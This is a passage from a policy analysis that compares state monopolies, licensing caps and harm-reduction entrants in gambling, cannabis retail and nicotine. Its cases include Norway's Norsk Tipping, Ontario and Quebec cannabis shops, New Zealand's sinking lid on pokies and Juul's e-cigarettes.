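The fall from 2005 to 2008 fits the other evidence, but the rate rose again in 2010, three years after most of the old machines had gone. Engebø and colleagues warn that the surveys did not all use the same methods. The 2022 figure comes from *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* (Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues, 2023), for which 26% of the people approached gave usable answers.

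The rise in 2019 came as gambling moved to mobile phones. The share of gamblers who played online rose from 29% in 2015 to 58% in 2019. The share of the population classed as problem gamblers, the worst category, then fell by more than half, to 0.6% by 2022. In Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*, Pallesen suggests that less advertising, tighter payment restrictions and a new debt register may explain the improvement. Any effect of those measures came on top of the slot machine ban, which was fifteen years old by 2022.

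### A state online casino

Norsk Tipping opened its own online casino in 2014 to win players back from foreign sites. Customers had to set a loss limit, and the company imposed a maximum. Engebø and colleagues describe a panel study that questioned people in 2013 and again in 2015. Few had played online casino or bingo games in 2013, and half of those players had stopped by 2015. Half of the rest were using the state's games, so only about a quarter of the original players had moved to the state's games.

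Most of the casino's customers were new to this kind of gambling, since participation in online casino and similar games rose from 1.6% to 5.6% while the use of foreign websites barely changed. Engebø and colleagues argue that foreign sites would have grown without the casino, as consultants estimated that online casino and bingo revenue in Europe rose by at least 65% between 2013 and 2018. This is plausible, but the number of players at Norsk Tipping's online casino has since almost doubled, from just over 200,000 to 400,000 in 2025, and Lotteritilsynet is worried about the effect on future gambling problems.

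The state casino is like a harm-reduction entrant, so the entry test applies. Helpline data give a rough idea of how harmful its games are compared with those on foreign sites. In 2025 online casino games were the main or only problem in 422 first-time conversations. Callers mentioned foreign sites in 383 of these and Norsk Tipping in 125, with 110 mentioning both. Norsk Tipping estimates that it has 65% of the online casino market, so foreign sites were mentioned nearly six times as often per krone lost. On these figures, the state casino is about 18% as harmful per krone lost as foreign sites, and it reduces total harm if more than 18% of its revenue would otherwise have gone abroad.

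This calculation may make Norsk Tipping look better than it is. Some of the 110 callers who mentioned both may have started with the state's games. A player who reaches Norsk Tipping's loss limit can also move to a foreign site, lose more there and blame that site. Nobody has measured the displacement rate directly. The share of casino players who had used a foreign site the last time they played fell from 44% in 2022 to 10% in 2025, but Lotteritilsynet replaced telephone interviews with a web panel in 2023, the year of the biggest drop.

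#### How much still goes abroad

Norway's channelling rate depends on which games are included. Lotteritilsynet estimates that foreign sites took about 13% of all gambling revenue in 2025, which gives a rate of 87%. For sports betting, casino games and horse racing, where foreign sites compete most directly, the rate is only about 69%. Both rates rely on an estimate that foreign sites earned 1.9 billion kroner, which partly assumes that players lose as much per visit there as at Norsk Tipping. Players probably lose more without loss limits, so the true rates may be lower.

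Norway also makes foreign gambling sites harder to use. It bans payment services from handling their transactions, and Lotteritilsynet, the gambling regulator, began blocking websites in 2025 and had blocked 238 by March 2026. The regulator thinks the payment ban has probably had the greatest effect on channelling gamblers to legal games, and says that the largest foreign companies have mostly left. The state company's market share is therefore partly due to restrictions on its rivals.

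The latest Norwegian figures on harm are mixed. Lotteritilsynet's *Samtalestatistikk 2025* (2026) reports that first-time helpline conversations about gambling rose by 44%, from 439 to 630, almost entirely because of online casinos. Total conversations about gambling rose by only 9%, because fewer were about people the helpline already knew of. The share of gamblers under 25 rose from 35% to 42%. The government's *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029* notes that Norsk Tipping's own figures since the 2022 survey show some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men.

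Safeguards at Norsk Tipping and Norsk Rikstoto have also failed at times. In 2025 Lotteritilsynet fined Norsk Tipping 36 million kroner because, for four months in 2024, people using its iPhone and iPad app could not exclude themselves from gambling. It fined Norsk Rikstoto 6 million kroner because 806 customers had been able to gamble beyond their loss limits. Norsk Rikstoto also lets customers add the past year's winnings to their loss limits, and 97% of its high-risk customers had switched this option on.

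In November 2025, after the regulator complained, Norsk Tipping made its pause and self-exclusion buttons easier to see. Exclusions from its casino then rose by 350%. Many players had apparently wanted to stop but had not known how, which suggests the company could have made this change much earlier.

### Sweden licenses its competitors

Sweden ended its monopoly on online betting and casino games in January 2019. By most estimates, companies without Swedish permission had been taking around half of online gambling, and the government expected to protect players better by licensing these companies than by trying to exclude them. Svenska Spel now competes with private firms online, although the state kept its exclusive right to slot machines. The government wanted at least 90% of gambling to take place with licensed companies, and the regulator has estimated the share at around 85% in recent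 years.

Much of the improvement did not require anybody to gamble differently, because when a foreign company obtained a Swedish licence, all its Swedish customers immediately counted as channelled. The company then had to follow Swedish rules, such as limits on bonuses and a national register through which people can exclude themselves from every licensed company at once. The register helps people who would otherwise have had to exclude themselves from one site after another, and more than 100,000 people have signed up.

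A rise in the channelling rate is therefore weak evidence about harm unless one also knows how harmful the legal games are. Suppose that unregulated sites do 100 units of harm for every million kronor lost, and a strict monopoly does 20, close to the rough estimate from the Norwegian helpline. With a channelling rate of 69%, the monopoly country averages about 45 units per million kronor lost. A country with licensed companies and a rate of 85% has a lower average only if those companies do less than about 35 units of harm. Even then, its total harm could be higher if competition and advertising made people gamble more.

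Engebø and colleagues note that gambling participation in Sweden fell gradually from 2005 to 2018. Any later fall might only continue that trend, so it is hard to draw conclusions from comparing Sweden before and after 2019.

### Finland ends Veikkaus's online monopoly

Finland will open online gambling and betting to licensed companies on 1 July 2027. The president confirmed the new Gambling Act on 16 January 2026, and companies have been able to apply for licences since March, according to *Finland's Gambling Market Reform* (Schröder). The government had earlier planned to open the market by January 2027. *Finland's Police Board Lists Its Gambling Licence Holders* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on 17 November that 25 companies had licences, up from 12 in October. Lotteries, scratchcards, casinos and slot machines in physical premises will stay under state control.

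Finland's reasons for reform resemble Sweden's. In Focus Gaming News' *In Finland, digital gambling, especially across borders, has challenged the monopoly system*, Jukka Tukia, a ministerial adviser who helped to draft the law, cites cross-border online gambling. By most estimates, foreign sites had taken around half of Finland's online gambling. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *General information on the gambling system reform*, the purpose is to prevent and reduce harm rather than to raise money. Problem gambling had become more common under the monopoly, rising from 3% of Finns in 2019 to about 4% in THL's 2023 survey.

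The ministry's proposal did not include blocks on payments or websites, but the ministry promised to assess the need for them once the market was running. The proposal would still let people use unlicensed sites, but would tax winnings from sites based elsewhere in the European Economic Area. Finland is therefore starting without the payment ban that the Norwegian regulator considers its most effective measure, and is relying more on licensed companies to attract players.

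### Whether a monopoly protects gamblers

The best argument for a monopoly is the loss limit. A customer who reaches Norsk Tipping's maximum has no other legal place to play the same games. Where several companies hold licences, the customer can move to another one unless the state makes them all share their data. Sweden had this problem during the pandemic, when it capped weekly deposits at online casinos at 5,000 kronor but applied the cap separately to each company. A government could require a single limit across all licensed companies, much as Sweden's exclusion register covers all of them. But those companies would have a strong financial reason to lobby against it, because much of their revenue comes from a few heavy losers.

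A monopoly can also choose what to promote. Norsk Tipping advertises its large lotteries, which cause the fewest problems. They also bring in most of its revenue, with number games and paper scratchcards supplying 6.7 billion of its 10.2 billion kroner in 2025. The state could therefore restrict the casino severely and still protect much of the funding for sport. Recently, however, revenue from online casino, bingo and scratch games rose by 11%, while revenue from number games and paper scratchcards fell by 2%.

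Critics think that the need for revenue will usually outweigh concern about harm. Carsten Jensen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, compared Norway's restrictive policy with Denmark's liberal one and concluded that governments seem to put addiction first only when the state does not profit directly from the gambling. Norway's slot machines fit this explanation, because private operators ran them. Rossow and Hansen (2016), in *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*, agree that the restrictions reduced gambling and probably problem gambling. They suggest that the ban on the machines was politically possible partly because the monopoly compensated for the lost revenue. This compensation also gave its recipients a stake in the games that replaced the machines. Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling* reports that regional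 authorities still protect the state companies because of the money for sport.

Licensing doesn't remove this motive, because Sweden taxes gambling companies on their revenue and so earns more when people lose more. Since 2024, Finland has used its general state budget to fund the organisations that used to depend on Veikkaus's profits. These organisations no longer lose money directly when gambling falls, but the treasury still does.

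Comparisons between countries do not show that a monopoly by itself protects gamblers. Pallesen and colleagues place Norway's rate of problem gambling above that of some Nordic neighbours and below that of others. Engebø and colleagues report that participation fell in Denmark between 2005 and 2016, during which the country opened online gambling to private companies, and rose in Finland between 2007 and 2015 under a monopoly. These surveys asked different questions in different years, and participation is a poor guide to heavy losses. Attitudes to gambling also influence both whether a country chooses a monopoly and how much its people gamble.

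State monopolies can also have very different policies. Finland's monopoly kept slot machines in supermarkets and petrol stations for years after Norway removed its own from such places. Norway's record gives much better evidence for removing the machines than for state ownership of their replacements. From July 2027, Finland may provide a better test of state ownership online, with Norway as the comparison because it is keeping its monopoly.

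## Limits on private licences: cannabis shops and gaming machines

Systembolaget and Norsk Tipping belong to the state, but most governments let private sellers trade in harmful products and limit how many sellers there can be. Canada and New Zealand provide evidence on whether such limits are enough to reduce harm. When Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, each province decided who could sell it, and the two largest, Ontario and Quebec, chose very different systems. In New Zealand, private pubs host gaming machines throughout the country, but some local councils let the number of machines fall over time and others do not.

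### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec gave all cannabis retailing to a public company, the Société québécoise du cannabis (SQDC). According to SQDC's *Rapport annuel 2026* (2026), the company's mission is to bring users into the legal market and keep them there without encouraging consumption. Customers must be at least 21, up from 18 before 2020. Products may contain no more than 30% THC, the main intoxicating chemical in cannabis. The company began selling cannabis vapes only in November 2025, and they have no added flavours.

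Ontario, where the minimum age is 19, began with a government website as the only legal cannabis seller. In 2019 it awarded a few private licences by lottery. Cannabis Equipment News' *Cannabis-Related ER Visits Jump After Retail Expansion* reports that the province capped the number of shops at 67 until April 2020, and had 742 shops 14 months after lifting the cap. A public agency, the Ontario Cannabis Store, still supplies the private shops and runs the website.

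The table compares Quebec and Ontario, with amounts in Canadian dollars. The Quebec figures come from SQDC (2026) and cover the year to March 2026. The Ontario figures come from two market-data firms. The number of shops is from Hoodie Analytics' *Ontario Cannabis Sales* (2026), and the sales figures are twelve times the October total in Headset's *Ontario Cannabis Sales* (2026).

| | Quebec | Ontario |
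|---|---|---|
| Shops | 110 | 1,624 |
| Residents per shop | about 82,000 | about 10,000 |
| Legal sales per resident | about $90 a year | about $150 a year |
| Sales per shop, including online sales | about $7.4 million a year | about $1.5 million a year |

The sources may treat sales tax differently, but tax is too small to explain the gap in sales per resident. Quebec's share of national sales is also low. The province has about 22% of Canada's population, but its $741.5 million in sales in the year to March 2025 was about 13% of the $5.5 billion national total that Business of Cannabis reports.

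High prices are not the reason. Quebec's average price was $5.63 a gram including tax in 2025–26. Ontario's private shops sold 338 million grams for about $1.9 billion in 2023, according to Grow Up Conference, or about $5.60 a gram. Based on sales figures in Mugglehead, Ontario's price was closer to $8.50 in the year to March 2021, so it fell by about a third as the number of shops grew. The SQDC also has to keep its prices low because it competes with illegal dealers. Nordic alcohol monopolies can keep prices high more easily because few of their customers have an illegal dealer to return to.

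Lower legal sales could mean that Quebecers use less cannabis or that they buy more of it illegally. The 2025 Quebec cannabis survey found that between 70% and 78% of users aged 21 and over got at least some of their cannabis from the SQDC. These figures count people who buy one gram there and the rest from a dealer, so they don't measure the company's market share. They also leave out users aged 18 to 20. The higher age limit may keep some people that age from using cannabis, but those who do use it can buy it only from illegal sources.

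The company's growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. The SQDC sold 165 tonnes in 2025–26, about 16 tonnes more than the year before, and attributes the increase mainly to six new shops and the vapes. It says its sales reduce illegal purchases. By the entry test, the benefit depends on the displacement rate, the share of the extra 16 tonnes that replaced illegal cannabis. Some customers came specifically for the vapes, which suggests they had been buying them elsewhere, but the company does not estimate how many had.

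### Shops and emergency visits

Ontario lifted its cap on cannabis shops in 2020, which let researchers study whether more shops led to more harm. Myran, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Emergency Department Visits for Cannabis Hyperemesis Syndrome*, found that emergency visits for this condition, which causes severe vomiting in some heavy users, rose 13-fold in seven and a half years. They linked the increase to the opening of the market but not to legalisation itself. Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues (2023), in *Cannabis-Involved Traffic Injury Emergency Department Visits After Cannabis Legalization and Commercialization*, found the same pattern for traffic injuries involving cannabis. But the cap was lifted just as the pandemic began, so these studies cannot separate the effect of the shops from that of lockdown.

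Legalisation may also have affected young adults before any shops opened. *The implementation and public health impacts of cannabis legalization in Canada* describes a study of one Ontario hospital that compared the six months before legalisation with the six months after, when only the website could sell cannabis legally. Visits for cannabis intoxication did not change significantly overall but rose by 56% among people aged 18 to 29.

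A study in the January 2026 issue of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* accounts for the effects of the pandemic better because it compares different parts of Ontario over the same period. *Effect of Nonmedical Cannabis Legalization and Exposure to Retail Stores* (2025), led by Erik Loewen Friesen of the University of Manitoba, tracked the opening of every cannabis shop in the province. It counted a neighbourhood as exposed once it had a shop within a kilometre. The researchers matched these neighbourhoods with similar ones that had no shop within that distance. The matched sample covered 10,574 neighbourhoods and 6.1 million people, with data from 2017 to 2022.

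Emergency visits due to cannabis were rising everywhere before the shops opened. *Neighborhood exposure to cannabis stores increases cannabis-related emergency department visits* (Wong and Dowling, 2025) reports that the monthly rate then rose slightly in exposed neighbourhoods, by 0.24 visits per 100,000 people, and fell by 1.06 in the others. The difference of 1.30 visits is a 12% increase relative to the unexposed neighbourhoods, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The gap was widest in the younger age groups. Among people aged 15 to 24, visits held steady near the shops and fell elsewhere. Neighbourhoods with more shops had larger increases.

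The effect is modest in absolute terms. About 3.3 million people lived within a kilometre of a shop by the end of 2022, so 1.30 extra visits per 100,000 people a month comes to roughly 500 a year across the province. The estimate depends on the assumption that visits near the shops would otherwise have fallen as they did elsewhere. Owners tended to open shops in cities and poorer districts, which the pandemic may have affected differently from other areas. Matching can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

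A lottery should reduce this problem, because chance decides which applicants can open a shop. *The impact of recreational cannabis retailer allocation on emergency department visits* (2025), led by Antony Chum of York University, used Ontario's 2019 draw to compare 278 areas, home to 11.2 million adults, from 2016 to March 2023. It found no significant effect on emergency visits related to cannabis, alcohol or opioids. York University announced the result in *Cannabis retail does not burden emergency rooms, York U study* (2025), saying the researchers had "debunked a myth".

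That goes too far, because the two studies are compatible. The areas in Chum's study had about 40,000 adults each, whereas Friesen's neighbourhoods had about 580 people. If a third of an area's residents lived close to a new shop and made 12% more emergency visits, the rate for the whole area would rise by only 4%, which would be easy to miss. Chum's team suggest that they may have found no effect partly because people could shop in the next area and because the website was already selling cannabis before any shop opened.

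The lottery also mattered only briefly. It allocated a few dozen licences, and after April 2020 areas that had missed out could get shops anyway, but the study's data continue for almost three more years. Because the lottery chose between applicants rather than places, the team also had to adjust for each area's likelihood of getting a shop. Chum's study is less open to the objection that shops open where demand is already higher, but it is too coarse to rule out an effect as large as the one Friesen's team found. A shop probably does cause a small increase in emergency visits among people living nearby.

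### Fewer shops or public ownership?

Neither study provides much evidence on whether Quebec's system is better than Ontario's, because both compare places within Ontario. A direct comparison of the two provinces would not isolate the effect of public ownership either, because Quebec also has fewer shops, a higher minimum age and stricter product rules.

The available evidence favours the number of shops as the explanation. CCSA, Canada's national centre on substance use and addiction, reports that provinces with higher cannabis sales and more shops per person generally had larger rises in hospital admissions due to cannabis after legalisation. Ontario's capped period also suggests that private ownership does little harm while shops are scarce, since private firms ran the shops and Myran's two studies found no increase linked to legalisation under those restrictions. But the capped period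 lasted only about a year, and 67 shops may have been too few to have a visible effect in a province of about 15 million people, whoever owned them.

Public ownership may matter more for how long a limit lasts. Ontario abandoned its cap within about a year of the first shops opening, and in May 2026 it let cannabis shops open at 7 a.m. instead of 9. The change matches the hours for alcohol sales in grocery and convenience stores, according to *Cannabis Retail Store Hours Extended*, a notice from the provincial regulator, AGCO. Ontario had also loosened its limits on those alcohol sales. Quebec has moved more slowly. It had 98 shops in mid-2024, according to SQDC (2025), and the company now plans to focus on improving its existing shops.

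However, the province earns money from cannabis sales. The SQDC brought the Quebec treasury $331 million in 2025–26, of which $251 million goes into a fund that mainly pays for cannabis research and prevention. As with the Swedish towns and their spirits companies, good causes get more money when people buy more.

### New Zealand's sinking lid

New Zealand's gaming machines, or "pokies", are a cleaner test of limits on private sellers, because the type of owner is the same everywhere and only the local rules differ. The Gambling Act 2003 allows up to 18 machines in a pub or club licensed before 17 October 2001 and nine in any licensed later. Each of the country's 67 local councils must also have a policy and review it every three years.

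Some councils repeat the national rules. Others cap the number of machines or venues, either at a fixed figure or in proportion to the population. The strictest policy is the sinking lid, which Erwin, Pacheco and Turcu (2021), in *Electronic gambling machines in New Zealand*, believe exists only in New Zealand. When a pub closes or moves, it gives up its machine licences and nobody can take them over. If a district has 100 machines and a pub with nine of them shuts, the maximum falls permanently to 91. New pubs get no machines, but existing pubs can keep theirs. Norway instead removed all its private slot machines at once.

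*Capping gambling in NZ* (Erwin, Lees and colleagues, 2020) estimated how machine numbers and spending changed between 2010 and 2018 when a council adopted a limit, relative to councils that had only the national rules. The estimates adjust for differences in population, deprivation and economic growth. Spending means players' losses per resident, adjusted for inflation.

| Council policy | Machines per 100,000 people | Venues per 100,000 people | Spending on machines |
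|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 67 fewer (15%) | 7 fewer | −10% |
| Cap in proportion to population | 85 fewer (19%) | 8 fewer | −14% |
| Sinking lid | 36 fewer (8%) | 4 fewer | −13% |

The average resident lost about NZ$186 a year on the machines, so a 13% cut is about NZ$24. The sinking lid reduced losses by 8% in the year it was adopted and by a further 5% the next year.

These effects appear suspiciously quickly. A sinking lid removes machines only as pubs close, so it should do little in its first year. The result for fixed caps is even odder, because no council set a cap below the number of machines it already had, so the caps themselves could not have removed 15% of them. Some councils probably used a sinking lid first and switched to a fixed cap once numbers had fallen, as Erwin and colleagues suggest, in which case the estimate for fixed caps includes the earlier decline. Councils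 that adopted limits may also have been discouraging gambling in other ways. The comparison group was also small, since only 14% of councils, or about nine, still had nothing beyond the national rules by 2016.

The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on spending. Contacts with gambling help services fell by 36% in the year a council adopted a sinking lid, but the change over two years was not statistically significant. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because a pub closing might lead some players to seek help and mean that others no longer need it. The study found no convincing effect on bankruptcies. It could not show whether problem gamblers or casual players had cut back, or whether either group had moved online.

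*A national public health programme on gambling policy development in New Zealand*, an earlier assessment, was more sceptical. It cites spending trends from 2007 to 2012, which showed no substantial or uniform reduction in losses from council policies. Players may have gone to another pub nearby or lost the same amount on fewer machines. A sinking lid also took effect only six months after a licence lapsed, and a new applicant could step in during that time.

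Total losses have since passed $1 billion a year. Mathias (2024), in *Sinking lids and rising profits*, reports that Porirua, a city with a sinking lid, had the highest takings per machine in the country. Inflation and population growth account for some of the rise in total losses, so the rise alone doesn't show that the policy failed. Between 2010 and 2018, national losses rose by 13.2% in cash terms but fell by 13.1% per head after inflation.

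In the most recent evaluation, *Economic and Social Costing of Gambling in Aotearoa New Zealand 2023-24*, Browne, Tulloch and colleagues (2025) applied Erwin and colleagues' 13% fall in spending to the whole country rather than testing the policy again. They assumed that harm would fall in line with spending and that a fifth of the reduction would reappear in other kinds of gambling. Machines in pubs and clubs cause an estimated $984 million of New Zealand's $4.2 billion annual cost of gambling harm. On these assumptions, a nationwide sinking lid would save $102 million a year, or 2.4% of the total. The real gain would be smaller, because about a third of councils already had a sinking lid in 2018.

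The same model predicts that stricter measures would achieve much more. Removing the machines from pubs and clubs would cut the total cost by 19%, and limiting each player's losses to $5,400 a year would cut it by 16%. The loss-limit estimate is optimistic because it ignores players who would reach the limit and gamble elsewhere, and Browne and colleagues find that offshore online machines already do more harm than the ones in pubs. A sinking lid achieves so little because it takes nothing from existing pubs, though this also makes it politically easier.

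### What a scarce licence is worth

Limiting the number of sellers raises the value of the remaining licences. In New Zealand, the number of gaming machines per head fell by 28.7% between 2010 and 2018, while spending on them per head fell by 13.1%, so the average remaining machine took in about 22% more after inflation. Porirua's machines each made more than $23,000 in the first three months of 2024. Venues can receive up to 16% of the takings, so a pub with nine such machines could earn about $130,000 a year from them.

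If the owner of a scarce licence can sell it, the buyer pays for its scarcity value up front and will see any tighter limit as confiscation. A sinking lid avoids this by making the licence worthless to anyone else, but it gives holders a strong reason never to move or close, because they would lose the machines for good. Holders of valuable licences will therefore tend to support limits that keep out newcomers and oppose those that would shrink their own business.

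Quebec keeps this value for the public. The SQDC's profit of $132 million is about $1.2 million for each of its 110 shops, and much of that would go to private firms if they held the licences and charged similar prices. Ontario gave away its first licences by lottery. In *Why Ontario should hold a second cannabis retail lottery*, the economist Ian Irvine argued that a province relying on private shops should let them compete, and so should issue more licences. The winners had an interest in keeping the cap, but there were at most 67 of them, and a waiting list of applicants wanted it lifted. Once the cap ended, competition eroded the value of a licence. Grow Up Conference's *Ontario cannabis retail, a 2023-2024 perspective* forecast that the typical shop's revenue would fall by about 13% in the following year. Ontario's shopkeepers would now have good reason to welcome a freeze on new licences,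 though not a cut that might close their own shops.

In New Zealand the organised opposition comes largely from the charitable trusts that run the machines, which must give at least 40% of the takings to community causes such as sport. The Lion Foundation, one of the largest, regularly argues against sinking lids when councils review their policies. It says the lids cut funding for community groups and the money goes to offshore online casinos instead. The second point is serious, and nobody has good enough data on online gambling to settle it. The Gaming Machine Association of New Zealand has also challenged the evidence of harm. It commissioned TDB Advisory's *Costs without Benefits* (2019), which criticises an official study that had found gambling did more harm than diabetes and arthritis.

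The trusts' grants give other groups a stake in the machines too, including the councils that regulate them, which also apply for the money. Porirua's council decided not to refuse it, and Hamilton's, which had refused it on principle, started accepting it again in 2023. Mathias cites research by the consultancy BERL, which found that the richest half of the community provides 26% of the machines' revenue but receives 88% of the grants.

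## Safer products from new sellers: e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and reformulated opioids

A harm-reduction entrant tries to change what people buy, whereas cannabis shops in Ontario and pubs in New Zealand sold much the same products as their rivals, and the debate was about how many sellers there should be. Nicotine is an obvious market for this approach, because tobacco smoke causes most of the disease, while nicotine mainly keeps people smoking. A company that supplied nicotine without smoke could keep smokers as customers and spare them most of the damage. By the entry test, the new product reduces total harm if the share of its sales that replaces cigarettes is larger than its harm as a fraction of the harm from cigarettes.

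### Juul

James Monsees and Adam Bowen, who had both smoked as design students at Stanford University, launched the Juul e-cigarette in 2015. It looked like a USB stick and heated a nicotine liquid in a sealed pod. According to CBS News, Monsees told Congress in 2019 that the aim was to "eliminate cigarettes for good". He was careful to add that Juul was not a product for quitting smoking, because American law would have treated a quitting aid as a medicine.

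Juul contained far more nicotine than earlier e-cigarettes. According to the education news site EdNC, its American liquid had 59 milligrams per millilitre, about three times as much as other brands. The EU and Britain cap nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre, and Juul sold a weaker version there. The high strength made Juul a better substitute for cigarettes, but also more addictive for people who had never smoked.

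Juul grew very quickly, and so did teenage vaping. E-cigarette use among American middle and high school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, reaching 20% according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. More than half of the young vapers in the 2019 national survey named Juul as their usual brand. Juul sold fruit and sweet flavours that appealed to teenagers. The anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative, in *5 takeaways from the congressional hearings on JUUL*, accuses the company of funding school and community programmes that reached children as young as eight.

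In December 2018 Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, bought 35% of Juul for $12.8 billion. Fortune's *Marlboro Maker Altria Makes Big Bet on E-Cigarettes With $12.8 Billion Stake* (2018) reported that the deal valued Juul at $38 billion and gave Altria a third of the board seats. In a statement that day, JUUL Labs (2018) admitted that it had been sceptical of taking a tobacco company's money, but said Altria had agreed to support its mission and leave it in control. Altria would also put Juul next to cigarettes in shops and advertise it inside cigarette packs.

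These terms were a good way to reach smokers, the only customers a new seller needs to displace cigarettes. But they gave the largest American cigarette company a say in the firm that had promised to make cigarettes obsolete. A $38 billion valuation is also hard to justify without rapid growth, and a pod sold to a teenager adds as much to sales as one sold to a smoker. The deal cannot explain the rise in teenage vaping, because much of that rise had already happened. Juul's statement acknowledged the problem, saying that "intent is not enough, the numbers are what matter".

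Juul stopped selling its fruit and sweet flavours in 2019, even though they had made up most of its sales. Altria's stake in Juul then lost nearly all its value. By mid-2023 Altria had agreed to settle most of the Juul lawsuits against it and had bought NJOY, a rival e-cigarette maker, according to Tobacco Tactics' *E-cigarettes*. Juul has laid off hundreds of staff and paid roughly $3 billion to settle government and private lawsuits over teenage use, according to ABC News' *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (2026). Law360's *3 Groups Of Vape Users Sue Juul Over Addiction* describes new cases in Delaware that accuse the company of misleading the public, as cigarette makers once did.

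#### Refusal and authorisation

Juul's products stayed on sale for years without authorisation while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed them. The company applied for authorisation in July 2020, and the FDA refused it in June 2022. *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market*, in The National Law Review, attributes the refusal to gaps in the toxicology data, including on possible damage to DNA and on chemicals that might leach from the pods. The FDA suspended the refusal within two weeks and withdrew it in June 2024. In July 2025 it authorised the Juul device with tobacco and menthol pods.

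The decision angered critics. Senator Durbin's office (2025) wrote in a letter that Juul had addicted millions of children, many of whom would never have smoked. In August 2026 the FDA also authorised an updated device, Juul2, with an age check that the owner can choose to switch on, so an adult can still give a child an unlocked device.

#### Teenagers after Juul

Teenage vaping has fallen by about three-quarters from its peak. FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* found that 5.2% of middle and high school students used e-cigarettes in 2025, while 1.7% used nicotine pouches and 1.4% smoked cigarettes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids points out that 1.4 million young people still vaped, over 40% of them frequently, and that vaping did not fall significantly from 2024.

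CSP Daily News' *FDA authorizes Juul e-cigarette device and menthol and tobacco pods* reports Juul's claim that under-age use of its products had dropped by 98% since 2019. This is plausible for teenagers who mainly use Juul, since only 3.2% of young vapers called it their usual brand in 2024. But 12.6% of young vapers, about 200,000 students, had used a Juul in the past month.

The withdrawal of Juul's flavours does not fully explain the wider fall. The federal minimum age rose to 21 in December 2019, and schools closed during the pandemic a few months later. Many teenagers also switched products. The share of high school vapers using disposable e-cigarettes, which the FDA's early crackdown on flavoured pods did not cover, rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Most teenagers who still vape use illegal disposables from China, which clearly shows both substitution and leakage.

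### Do e-cigarettes help smokers quit?

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, because smokers who choose to vape may be keener to quit than those who don't. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updated *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026. The review covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers.

Cochrane estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 in 100 using nicotine replacement such as patches or gum and 5 in 100 with counselling alone or no support. Cochrane is confident in the comparison with nicotine replacement, which rests on 11 trials with 4,114 people. It is less sure of the comparison with little or no support, because participants in those trials knew which treatment they were getting. HealthDay (2026) reported on an overview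 of 14 reviews in which all 21 comparisons favoured e-cigarettes.

More than 90% of smokers who try e-cigarettes in these trials are therefore still smoking six months later, a modest result given the high hopes for the product. The pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*, 2026) that the review does not show vaping to be better than a patch combined with a faster-acting product and good counselling. However, many of the trials used older devices that delivered less nicotine than Juul.

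Juul's own figures are much higher. FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025) describes the evidence behind the agency's authorisation of Juul, including a company study that followed adult smokers for two years after they first bought a Juul. The table compares that study with a national survey that the FDA also cites and with the Cochrane trials.

| Evidence | Stopped smoking with e-cigarettes | Stopped smoking without them | Difference in percentage points |
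|---|---|---|---|
| Juul's study of its buyers | 38–52% | 5–6% (unaided, from other studies) | 32–47 |
| National survey, 2018–2021 | 31% | 20% | 11 |
| Cochrane, against nicotine replacement | 8–10% | 6% | 2–4 |
| Cochrane, against little or no support | 8–10% | 5% | 3–5 |

Juul's study compares people who had just paid for an alternative to cigarettes with people in other studies, so the difference may largely reflect who bought a Juul. The national survey compares people over the same years, but smokers still chose for themselves whether to vape. In a separate trial that Juul ran online, 17.9% of people given its tobacco-flavoured pods said a year later that they had not smoked in the past month. Juul's effect on a typical buyer is probably well below the company's figure and may be above Cochrane's.

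### Did Juul reduce harm?

American law applies a version of the entry test. Before authorising a new tobacco product, the FDA must weigh the benefit to smokers who switch against the risk to people who would otherwise not use tobacco.

The FDA's toxicologists estimated the lifetime cancer risk from Juul at less than 5% of the risk from a standard research cigarette, based on the chemicals in the vapour rather than on cancer cases. The estimate leaves out heart and lung disease, for which the FDA notes some evidence of harm from vaping.

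The displacement rate is harder to estimate, but public figures give a rough idea. Juul says more than two million American adults have switched to its products from cigarettes. Cochrane's results suggest that about half of the people who quit with e-cigarettes would have quit anyway, so about one million quit because of Juul. About 5.3 million students vaped in 2019. On the pessimistic assumption that all of them used Juul and none would otherwise have used nicotine, Juul had about 7.3 million users. About one million of them would otherwise have smoked, so the displacement rate was about 14%.

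On these assumptions, Juul reduced harm if vaping does less than about 14% as much damage as smoking. It passes easily at the FDA's figure of 5% and fails at 20%. Other assumptions change the result:

- If half the students would have vaped another brand anyway, they drop out of the calculation because Juul replaced something equally harmful. The displacement rate rises to about 22%.
- If Juul's claim is too generous and only 300,000 adults quit because of it, the rate falls to about 4%, and Juul fails even at 5%.
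- If some students went on to smoke because of Juul, the damage is much greater. With vaping at 5%, one in eight of the 5.3 million becoming long-term smokers would wipe out the whole benefit.

Cigarette smoking among students has kept falling, which is evidence against a large effect of the last kind. But most of the students of 2019 have left school, so recent school surveys miss them. The calculation also treats all users alike, though a teenager who vapes for a year is harmed far less than one who vapes for life. It also leaves out people who vape but keep smoking. The FDA notes that these people generally do not have lower levels of several toxic substances in their bodies than people who only smoke, though Juul's own study found lower levels in people who halved the number of cigarettes they smoked.

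Juul submitted its own model, in which all e-cigarettes together prevent 2.5 million early deaths in the United States by 2100. Juul attributed between 875,000 and 1.25 million of these prevented deaths to its own products by assuming a market share of 35–50%. The FDA rejected that assumption because Juul's share had dropped to 17.8% by 2024. At that share, the figure would be about 445,000 deaths prevented. The FDA thought the model probably overestimated the benefit but accepted that there was one.

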